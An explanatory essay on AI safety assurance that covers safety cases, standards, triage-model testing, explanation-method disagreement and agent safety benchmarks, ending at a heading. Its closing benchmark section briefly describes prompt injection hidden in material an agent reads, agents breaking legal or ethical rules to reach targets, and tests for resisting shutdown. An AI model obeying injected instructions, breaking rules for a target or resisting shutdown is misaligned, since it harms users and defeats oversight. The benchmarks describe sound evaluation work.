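# Disagreement over methods in AI safety assurance: healthy experimentation or a need for common standards?

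## What is AI safety assurance, and what would agreement on best practice mean?

AI safety assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. That confidence has to rest on evidence, because the people who need it, such as a hospital board or a regulator, usually did not build the system and cannot easily check it themselves. The practice comes from accounting, where independent auditors examine a company's figures for the people who rely on them. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that advised on data and AI, sets out how the idea might apply to AI. It distinguishes the problem of finding out whether a system deserves trust from the problem of getting that evidence to the people who must decide, in a form they can use. *Assuring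 the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) uses the word "assurance" more narrowly, to mean producing evidence that a machine-learned component is safe enough for its intended use.

Engineers have many techniques for this work and have not agreed which to use. Suppose a hospital wants a model to help sort patients as they arrive in the emergency department. The model uses each patient's symptoms, age and medical history to suggest how urgently a clinician should see them, and a nurse can overrule it. The model could under-triage, leaving a seriously ill patient in the slow queue, or over-triage, sending someone with a mild complaint ahead of people who need the bed more.

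### The main tools

An explanation method is a technique for finding out why a model gave a particular output, or what happens inside it. One common family, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to the output. On the triage model, it might show that a low urgency rating for a woman with chest pain rested mainly on her age, which a cardiologist would want to know before the hospital used the model. Other methods examine a model's internals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. Explanation methods can help the hospital catch right answers that rest on bad reasons. For example, a model may have learned that patients who arrive by ambulance are urgent. This is true often enough for the model to score well, but it doesn't help the model recognize the urgency of a stroke patient who walks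 in.

A safety test runs a system on chosen cases and scores the output. A safety benchmark is a safety test with fixed tasks and scoring rules, so that people can compare models. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to what the hospital needs. The researchers work for Verily, whose Personal Health Assistant questions patients about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. The app ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers generated 800 fictional cases using published telephone-triage protocols, had a simulated patient converse with the app, and asked a panel of physicians to rate the urgency of each case without seeing the app's answer. After dropping duplicates and two patients under 18, they analysed 772 cases. The app rated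 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) too low. The hospital can use that figure, though the researchers warn that simulated patients may not predict performance with real ones.

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the triage model, the top claim might be that using it in this department does not make missed emergencies more likely than if nurses worked alone. Supporting claims would cover the test results, the nurse's power to overrule the model, and monitoring after launch. Writing the argument down can reveal gaps, such as a model tested only on adults in a hospital that treats many children. England's National Health Service (NHS) already uses safety cases. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists a safety case report among the key documents, along with a hazard log and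 a risk management plan, and NHS guidance gives a hospital the right to ask the manufacturer for its report. People disagree about how to build and judge such arguments. The disagreement is partly between two schools described in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), one from alignment research and one from older safety engineering.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, usually by an outside party. An auditor could check whether the manufacturer froze the model before testing it, or whether the hospital acts on the incidents in its log. People also use the word more loosely. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, for instance, reports what most engineers would call a test. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) distinguishes compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard,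 from risk assurance, which is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it might do, and notes that "audit" is used for both. This matters because an auditor without agreed criteria has to rely on personal judgement, and CDEI's roadmap describes the result as closer to advice.

Standards supply those criteria. They are agreed technical documents written by standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and IEEE. CDEI's roadmap sorts them into four kinds: foundational standards define terms, process standards describe how an organisation should work, measurement standards specify how to measure a property, and performance standards set the threshold a system must meet. A measurement or performance standard would let the hospital compare two triage models from different manufacturers, which it mostly cannot do at present. In the EU, harmonised standards also carry legal weight.

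### Why older safety methods do not carry over directly

Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification. Engineers write down what a system such as a brake controller must do, break that into requirements for each part, and check the parts and then the whole against what they wrote. The process was never as tidy in practice. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells an old case of a chemical reactor whose control software had to "leave all controlled variables as they were" if a fault occurred. The systems engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant the setting of the catalyst valve, which happened to be open, and the reactor overheated.

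The gap is wider with a learned model because nobody writes its rules. Developers collect examples, and training adjusts the model until its errors on them are small. The examples stand in for the specification, and they are only as good as the judgements in them. In the Verily test, the reviewing physicians were unanimous on 409 of the 770 cases that received a usable rating. The app under-triaged 3 of the 312 cases that they all agreed were urgent, and 25 of the other 94 urgent cases, more than a quarter. Some of those 25 were surely real mistakes, but the "right answer" in such cases is a vote among doctors who disagreed, with a rule for breaking ties. Such disagreement is not unusual. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department using machine learning* cites a study of 500 emergency patients in which all the evaluators chose the same category for only 23.8%. Engineers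 can still write and check partial specifications, such as "never recommend self-care for a suspected stroke", but they cannot write a complete one.

The other obstacle is that neural networks are hard to inspect. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the line that sets a patient's priority. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, and researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for work on the internals of such networks, report that a single neuron often represents many unrelated concepts. Shaw adds that because these models are statistical, any assurance about their output can only be probabilistic. A hospital can learn roughly how many emergencies in a thousand the model misses under test conditions, but it can't get a proof that the model misses none.

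Existing safety standards and techniques only partly suit AI. Two NHS standards govern the safety of health software in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) objects that both assume predictable software with fixed logic, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* concedes that they do not adequately address AI. Individual safety techniques can also be hard to apply. Failure modes and effects analysis, for example, examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. A valve can stick, but it is hard to say what it would mean for one of a model's learned numbers to fail. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that AI researchers who adopt such techniques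 often lose sight of the setting for which safety engineers designed them. Much of existing practice still works for AI, including the hazard log and the named officer who answers for it, but the final step of checking the product against a complete description of correct behaviour does not.

### Five levels of agreement

"The field does not agree" can mean several things, and some are much less worrying than others. A field can agree at five levels.

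| Level | What practitioners share | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of terms | Under-triage is a rating below the urgency the patient needs |
| Aims | The properties a safe system should have | Few missed emergencies, without swamping the department |
| Process | The steps an organisation takes | Appoint a safety officer, keep a hazard log, test before launch |
| Technique | The method that produces each piece of evidence | Five physicians rate each case blind, and the commonest rating counts as correct |
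| Acceptance criterion | The result that counts as safe enough | The model under-triages fewer than 5% of urgent cases |

Agreement at one level does not bring agreement at the next. Two hospitals can define under-triage and over-triage identically and still want a model to strike a different balance between them. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of triage for children, makes that balance depend on a department's capacity, crowding and tolerance for missed cases. A quiet rural hospital can handle many false alarms, but in a packed city hospital they may delay care for the patients it is trying to protect.

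Agreeing on aims doesn't settle the process either. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted clinical risk management to stay compulsory, and all named AI governance as a critical gap in the standards. So they agreed that patients must be safe and that there must be a procedure, but the procedure for AI had not yet been written.

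The difference between agreeing on a process and agreeing on a technique is especially clear in research on triage tools. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for studies that had tried triage tools prospectively on real patients. They found four, all of rule-based tools, since no study of a machine-learned system qualified. The four teams had followed much the same process but measured different things. One compared the tool with a nurse's assessment, another with a physician's, and another with a telephone nurse's advice, while the fourth checked whether the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Reported under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the team with the lowest figure had counted only missed urgent cases that might lead to harm. Results can also vary widely within a study,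 depending on the definition used. In one study of 877 patients, the tool matched the nurse's category exactly in 53.7% of cases, but its advice was safe in 97.6% by the study's own definition. When Alamoudi and colleagues recalculated the errors with one common cut-off, the studies' results moved closer together, though large differences remained. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes a different technique, which scores a triage tool on matters such as the questions it asks and the clarity of its language, as well as on urgency.

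Even if everyone adopted the Verily technique, the hospital would still have to decide what result is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues found no authoritative consensus on acceptable error rates for remote triage of adults, so they drew their 5% limit for urgent cases partly from the American College of Surgeons' guidance on trauma care. That figure is less firm than it looks, because EAST's *Triage of the Trauma Patient*, from an association of trauma surgeons, describes the College's field triage scheme as based on under-triage of 5–10%. Verily's researchers also required the upper end of the margin of error to fall below 5%. It was 9.8%, so the app failed. On the unanimous cases alone, the upper end was 2.8%, and the app would have passed.

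Others have accepted much worse performance. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) calls a hospital triage model "fit for pilot deployment" after it caught 61.5% of high-urgency cases in synthetic data, missing more than a third. A hospital might also prefer to compare the model with its own staff. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates of 14.5% to 33% in emergency departments that use validated triage systems, though that range includes both dangerous errors and those that only waste resources. Under CDEI's roadmap, people would agree on measures before setting thresholds. The borrowed 5% suggests that people can also adopt a threshold before agreeing on measures, and without the measurement method that gave it meaning.

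### Three meanings of "best practice"

People who call for best practice may mean what most practitioners do, what experts recommend, or what evidence shows to work. These can be very different. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a survey of NHS organisations in England that found 14,848 digital health technologies in use, most of them presumably not AI. About 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured, although the law requires a formal risk assessment. If best practice meant common practice, a hospital could follow it without documenting any safety assurance.

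Expert recommendations are a better guide, and there are plenty of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, recommends reusable templates for safety cases because they reduce subjectivity and help teams that have never written one. Both benefits are plausible, but whether hospitals that use the templates go on to miss fewer emergencies is a separate question. Answering it requires method validation, which means showing by experiment that a technique measures what it is meant to measure and gives repeatable results when different people use it.

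This kind of validation is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm. Shaw makes the more basic complaint that software engineers lack consistent descriptions of their assurance techniques, with the cost, coverage and rigour of each. She asks for a "field guide" so that engineers can choose techniques on a better basis than habit.

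### The dispute

Methodological diversity means that a field uses several techniques for the same assurance task. Convergence means that the field narrows these to one or a few that most practitioners accept. People disagree about how much of each AI safety assurance needs now.

Supporters of convergence argue first that it would protect buyers. Hospitals are choosing triage tools today, and a hospital that cannot compare two tools has little protection against a manufacturer that picks whichever test its product passes. Practitioners also struggle to know what each of dozens of measures captures, which is why CDEI's roadmap called for some consolidation in the measurement of bias. On this view, the common method need not be the best one. If everybody uses it, people will find its faults and can correct them, whereas the faults of a method that one team used once may never be found.

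The case for diversity is that few assurance methods have been validated, so choosing a standard now would mean guessing which works best. That choice may be hard to undo once auditors have trained in the method and regulators have written it into their rules. Economists call this lock-in, where a field keeps an early choice because switching costs too much, even if a better option exists. The UK government declined to certify assurance processes for the time being partly because doing so "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Different methods also catch different faults. If every manufacturer tunes its triage model to the same test, no hospital will catch the faults that test misses.

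## Do competing explanation methods give different answers?

They often do. Researchers have measured the disagreement most thoroughly for feature attribution. Two attribution methods applied to the same model and the same patient may rank different inputs as most important. Some of this disagreement comes from how the methods calculate their scores, so it helps to see what the common ones compute.

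### How four methods compute an attribution

The gradient is the simplest method. For each input, or feature, it measures how fast the model's output would change if that feature rose by a tiny amount from its value in the case being explained and the other features stayed the same. The model's behavior further from that case does not affect the gradient.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, a reference case that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an average patient. The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual case x, averages the slope along that line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

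IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The numbers for all the features add up to the model's output for the case minus its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. It treats the features as the players. All the features start out absent, which usually means set to baseline values, and are then added one at a time. SHAP measures how much the output changes when each feature is added, and averages this change over every possible order. The resulting numbers are also complete. The computation doubles with each extra feature, so beyond about twenty features the software usually has to estimate the average from a sample.

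LIME makes altered copies of the case with some features switched off, runs the model on them, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The equation's coefficients are the attributions. Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), points out that KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, uses the same procedure with a particular set of weights that makes the coefficients Shapley values.

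Suppose a model computes a risk score from two measurements:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ + 0.5x₂

A patient has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, which gives a score of 4.5. The baseline is (0, 0), where the score is 0.

The gradient uses only the two slopes at the patient's values, which are 2x₁x₂ = 6 for x₁ and x₁² + 0.5 = 1.5 for x₂.

Integrated Gradients uses the points (α, 3α) on the line from the baseline, with α running from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ at each point is 6α², which averages 2 over the line. Since x₁ moved by 1, its attribution is 2 × 1 = 2. The slope for x₂ is α² + 0.5, which averages 5/6. Since x₂ moved by 3, its attribution is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

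Calculating the Shapley values requires the score with only one feature present: f(1, 0) = 0 and f(0, 3) = 1.5. If x₁ is added first, the score doesn't change, and adding x₂ then raises it by 4.5. If x₂ is added first, the score rises by 1.5, and adding x₁ then raises it by 3. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 1.5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.

LIME's answer depends on the copies' weights. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight and there is no penalty for complexity, the best-fitting equation has coefficients of 2 and 3.5.

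| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 1.5 | Change in the score per unit, for a tiny change at (1, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2.5 | Shares of the rise from 0 to 4.5, along a straight line |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 3 | Shares of the same rise, averaged over orders of joining |
| LIME (halving weights) | 2 | 3.5 | Coefficients of a linear fit to the four on/off combinations |

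The gradient ranks x₁ as four times as important as x₂, while the other three methods rank x₂ higher. None of the four methods is in error. The gradient measures sensitivity at one point, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide a total between the features. These two differ from each other only in how they divide the term x₁²x₂, which equals 3 and depends on both features. It is reasonable either to split this term evenly, as Shapley values do, or to give x₁ two thirds because it is squared, as Integrated Gradients does.

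The baseline can matter more than the method. If we compare the same patient with a baseline person at (0, 3), who has the same x₂, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so the top feature changes even though the model and the patient are the same.

### How often practitioners meet the problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Neely and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that several methods rank features differently, but Krishna's team also interviewed practitioners about such disagreements. They spoke to 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, all of whom used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

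Differences in the raw numbers did not bother them much, because 24 of the 25 thought numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared whether the explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One recalled a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare a set of features that the user picks, using rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. In the example above, the gradient and the Shapley values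 have a feature agreement of 0 for k = 1. For k = 2, their sign agreement is perfect and their rank agreement is 0. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on all six measures, even though their numbers differ.

The team then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They applied the methods to models for four datasets, covering 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS data), 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement looked better, but COMPAS has only seven features and the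 researchers compared the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three.

On the news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. Photographs produced both the highest and the lowest agreement. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of a picture, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

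Finally, the team showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies (24 according to the paper's introduction) and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is a poor rule for safety work, because one purpose of an explanation is to catch a model that gets right answers for unexpected reasons.

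The paper's headline figure from this study is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure is based on the 14 people who had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two used some measure of how faithful the explanation was to the model. In the journal version, Krishna et al. (2024) write more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics", which is about as much as a sample of 14 can support.

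### Measures of a good explanation conflict too

One way to choose between methods is to score their explanations, but nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with, so researchers use indirect measures. Some test faithfulness, for instance by deleting the features an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. Others test robustness, meaning whether the explanation stays similar under small changes to the input, or complexity, meaning whether it is concise enough to read.

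Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested whether such measures agree. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods to images and 3D data and scores the results with 20 measures, for 7,560 combinations in all. For each method, they checked whether the measures of one criterion ranked it more consistently than random rankings would. On images, the measures did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and two other methods, but in only about 27% of cases for another four, including the simple technique of covering part of an image and watching the output. Some criteria have as few as three measures, so the test will miss some real agreement. Even so, most studies use only one or two measures and could easily reach a different ranking with others.

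The three measures of complexity agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues think they are misleading. All three treat each pixel separately, so they favour explanations that pick out a few isolated pixels over those that highlight one compact region, which a person would find easier to read. Measures can agree because they share a flaw, so consensus alone may not settle the matter.

The choice of method can also change how models compare. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted regions shifted during fine-tuning, the last phase of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly before and after fine-tuning. With the attribution method LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations,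 with an overlap of 0.777 between the regions highlighted before and after, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, a related method, DenseNet201 ranked first, with 0.690 to InceptionV3's 0.643. The third network came last with both methods, so the choice of method did not determine the whole ranking, but a manufacturer could still choose the method that made its product look better.

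### What no attribution method can promise

Some of these limits are mathematical, so better software will not remove them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what a person can infer about a model from an attribution. For example, a clinician who sees that age has a positive attribution might want to know whether the triage model would rate the patient as more urgent if she were slightly older. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They call a method linear if, whenever a model just adds up one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

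Suppose a model adds up one function per feature. By linearity, the attribution for age depends only on the age function. By completeness, it must equal that function's value at the patient's age minus its average value over the baseline, so it does not depend on the slope at the patient's age. For example, the functions t and 3t − 2t² both equal 0 at a baseline of t = 0 and 1 at the patient's age of t = 1, so every complete and linear method gives age an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet a small increase in t from there raises the first function and lowers the second. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent such pairs for almost any behaviour near the patient.

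Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of hypothesis tests. A test is any rule that uses an attribution to decide, for example, whether a model's output rises or falls with age. They score the rule by its lowest rate of correct answers across all models whose output rises, and its lowest rate across all models whose output falls. The two rates add up to one for a coin toss, and no rule that relies on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total.

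This is a worst case, and training on real data presumably rules out many strange functions. But the team's experiments on eight standard datasets showed that such methods can also fail on average. They recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it directly, for example by changing the age and running the model again. For very small changes the plain gradient is enough, and in the worked example it correctly identifies x₁ as the feature the score is more sensitive to.

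Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different kind of limit, which applies when a developer retrains the same model and some of its features are collinear. Collinear features rise and fall together, as income and debt-to-income ratio tend to do in lending data. The proof concerns three properties of a feature ranking. A ranking is faithful if it matches the attributions of the model it explains, stable if it stays the same when the developer retrains with a different random seed, and complete (in a different sense from the one above) if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

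No ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose features A and B carry nearly the same information. Training can then produce one good model that relies more on A and another, just as good, that relies more on B. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. Whichever feature it puts first, the ranking is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the other.

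The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics step by step, as part of a body of 305 theorems. The core result assumes only that such pairs of models exist, so the practical question is how often they do. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. (They also describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a misreading, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.)

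The proposed remedy allows ties in the rankings. A developer trains at least 25 models, averages their SHAP values and reports a tie when two features cannot be separated, which reduces reversals to below 1%. The drawback is that an average over 25 models describes the training procedure better than it describes the one model that a hospital installs. The result matters for the wider dispute because even if everyone used only SHAP, rankings would still change from one training run to the next.

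Explanations can also change with the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used the same explanation method, SHAP, to compare pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. For example, a tree-based model rated one defendant high-risk mainly because of prior convictions, while a logistic regression gave the same rating mainly because of age. Both explanations may well be correct in such cases, because two models can reach the same prediction using different features.

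### Is the disagreement only apparent?

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement is uninformative about the models. Their survey traces attribution methods back to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered copies of the input to try, and, for methods that pass credit backwards through a network, which quantity to preserve. Methods based on different choices compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to match.

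Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give good evidence for this view in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight popular methods, including the four above, all approximate the model with a simple linear one, but over different neighbourhoods of the case and with different measures of error. A linear approximation to a curved model cannot be accurate everywhere. They prove that any explanation that works well in one neighbourhood fails in some other, so it makes sense to look for the best method only after deciding which neighbourhood matters. Their mathematics also suggests which methods should resemble each other. SmoothGrad turns into the plain gradient as the noise shrinks, and Integrated Gradients turns into gradient times input as its line shrinks towards the case. These two pairs were the ones that consistently agreed in the COMPAS experiments of Krishna and colleagues.

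To tell real disagreement from apparent disagreement, Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output (a raw score or a probability, for example) and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and what each takes an absent feature to mean.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger computing budget.
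4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

This would disqualify much of the older evidence. The 2022 experiments on tabular data do well on steps 1 and 3, since all the methods explained the same predictions and the researchers ran them until the results settled. But they fail step 2 because the plain gradient has no baseline.

The protocol is less decisive than it looks, however. Sarpong and Commey say that two methods that share every choice should give the same numbers apart from approximation error, which step 3 handles, so almost any disagreement counts as apparent. The steps also leave out the path. In the worked example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values explain the same output from the same baseline with no approximation, so the protocol would probably classify their difference as substantive, although it comes entirely from how they split a joint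 effect.

The larger difficulty is that experts disagree about which choices are right. When features are correlated, SHAP can fill in an absent feature with values drawn without regard to the rest of the case, or with values typical of similar cases. The survey cites one group of researchers who recommend the first approach for almost every purpose, and another who object that it runs the model on cases that would never occur, such as a newborn with a long history of smoking. *GRANITE* (2026), one of several recent attempts to locate the problem, shows that dependence between features can make explanations disagree even where the features do not interact in the model. Changing the settings of a single method can also change its explanation. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers covered parts of an image with a grey square, and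 the explanation shifted when they changed the square's size.

The reply is partly right. Many methods conflict because they answer different questions, and Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist would at least make those questions explicit. But a hospital that sees "main factor: age" on a screen cannot tell which question this answers. A standard method could exist for a question as specific as "Would this patient's rating change if she were ten years younger?", but "Which feature mattered most?" is too vague to have one.

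### Is there one correct account of a large model?

Attribution is harder with large language models because the same prompt can produce different answers, and it is unclear whether to explain a word, a sentence or a whole document. Many researchers instead try to work out the mechanism inside the network, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. They can examine the network's internals, but their methods can be expected to converge only if the evidence could single out one explanation, a property known as identifiability.

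Suppose a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It might compute "at least one is on" and "both are on", then subtract the second from the first, or it might compute "only the left is on" and "only the right is on", then add them. Both accounts fit every input and output, so testing those can't show which is right. A researcher has to change an internal value and see whether the output responds as expected under one account but not the other.

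*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states that, in general, researchers cannot distinguish models with different inner structures if those models respond identically to every intervention the researchers perform. More interventions can rule out more accounts of a model's structure, but several may remain. The paper also compares what common tools measure with what people take them to show. For example, decoding a concept from a model's internal activity does not by itself show that the model represents the concept. Other tools break the activity down into simpler components by finding the breakdown that best reconstructs the original under some constraint, such as a limit on how many components are active at once. A different constraint may yield different components.

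This may matter less for assurance than it first seems. To judge whether a model will behave dangerously, a reviewer does not necessarily need to know the one true mechanism. An account that correctly predicts how the model responds to the relevant changes would be enough, even if a rival account makes the same predictions.

Judging explanations by their predictions would also make agreement more plausible. Two laboratories with incompatible theories of how a model works could still compare how often their tools catch the same planted fault.

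### What explanations can add to a safety argument

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, worked out where explanations fit in a safety case. Their example model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia. The team chose a neural network, which scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which people can interpret directly, scored 0.827. If the scores had been close, the team would have preferred the simpler model and had much less need for separate explanations.

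Explanations can help developers while they are building a model. The team trained one network without the patients whose breathing tubes had to be put back in and another with those patients included, then found a patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the reintubated patients was right that this patient should stay on the ventilator. The team then searched for the training cases that had most influenced the prediction, which is a way to find mislabelled or unrepresentative data.

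Jia and colleagues give explanations a limited role in validating the finished model. Ordinary testing measures error rates. Established software engineering provides evidence that the software is correctly built and gives the same result for the same input, and they see no use for explanations there. Explanations help with the clinical side, where a ranking of features lets clinicians check that the model relies on medically sensible factors. A counterfactual, which is a version of the case altered as little as possible to get a different prediction, helps to measure robustness, because the model is harder to fool if a case has to change more before the prediction flips.

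The research on disagreement casts more doubt on the ranking than on the counterfactual, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered case and see whether the prediction changes. There is no such check on a ranking, and if clinicians approve it because it looks sensible, they are relying on intuition, as the data scientists did. A safety case for a triage model that cites a ranking should therefore state which method and baseline produced it, and whether it stayed much the same after the model was retrained.

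A claim that the model ignores a feature needs different evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means that an attribution of zero for ethnicity does not show that ethnicity has no effect. Rerunning the same cases with only the ethnicity changed would test for a direct effect, but would miss effects that work through other features, such as postcode.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". They also list other protections, including a rule that certain words should make an online triage system trigger an emergency response without asking further questions. A hospital can test that rule without first working out why the model gives the ratings it does.

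## Do competing safety tests rank the same models differently?

A hospital that judges a model by its behaviour still has to choose a test, and the choice can change which model looks safest. The most direct evidence concerns agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails, running code or moving money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour that appeared between 2023 and early 2026, and tests twelve models on four of them.

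### Forty benchmarks, six design choices

Li and colleagues sort the benchmarks along six axes. One is the source of the pressure to misbehave, which can be a user who asks for something harmful, text an attacker planted in the agent's surroundings, an incentive built into the task, other agents, or the agent's own tendencies. The other five are how realistic the environment is, what powers the agent has, how the benchmark scores a run, whether it assesses single actions or broader patterns, and whether it also measures the agent's usefulness.

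Many of the 40 benchmarks share design features. Thirty-four run in a simplified sandbox, and 26 give the agent only a fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measure safety alone, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score. Only six test for tendencies such as resisting shutdown, and none is mainly designed to check whether an agent behaves the same way when a request is reworded.

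The four benchmarks in the experiment work as follows:

- AgentHarm asks the agent outright to do something harmful, such as commit fraud.
- AgentDojo gives it a harmless task but hides an attacker's instruction in the material it has to read, a trick known as prompt injection.
- InjecAgent also tests prompt injection, with different tasks and tools.
- ODCV-Bench sets the agent a performance target and records whether it breaks legal or ethical rules to reach it.

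### How Kendall's W measures agreement

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings of the same items agree, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. To calculate it, add up each model's ranks across the tests. If the tests agree, the safest model collects low ranks everywhere and the least safe collects high ones, so the sums are far apart. If the tests disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the sums bunch together. The formula is:

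W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S measures how spread out the sums are. S is the total of the squared differences between each model's sum and the average sum. The formula divides S by its largest possible value.

Suppose three tests rank four models, with 1 as the safest:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Sum of ranks | Squared distance from 7.5 |
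|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2.25 |

The last column adds up to S = 5, so W = (12 × 5) / (9 × 60) = 0.11. Tests 1 and 2 largely agree, and W for those two alone is 0.8. Test 3 roughly reverses their order, which brings W for all three close to zero. W can therefore be low even when some of the tests largely agree.

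### Four tests, twelve models

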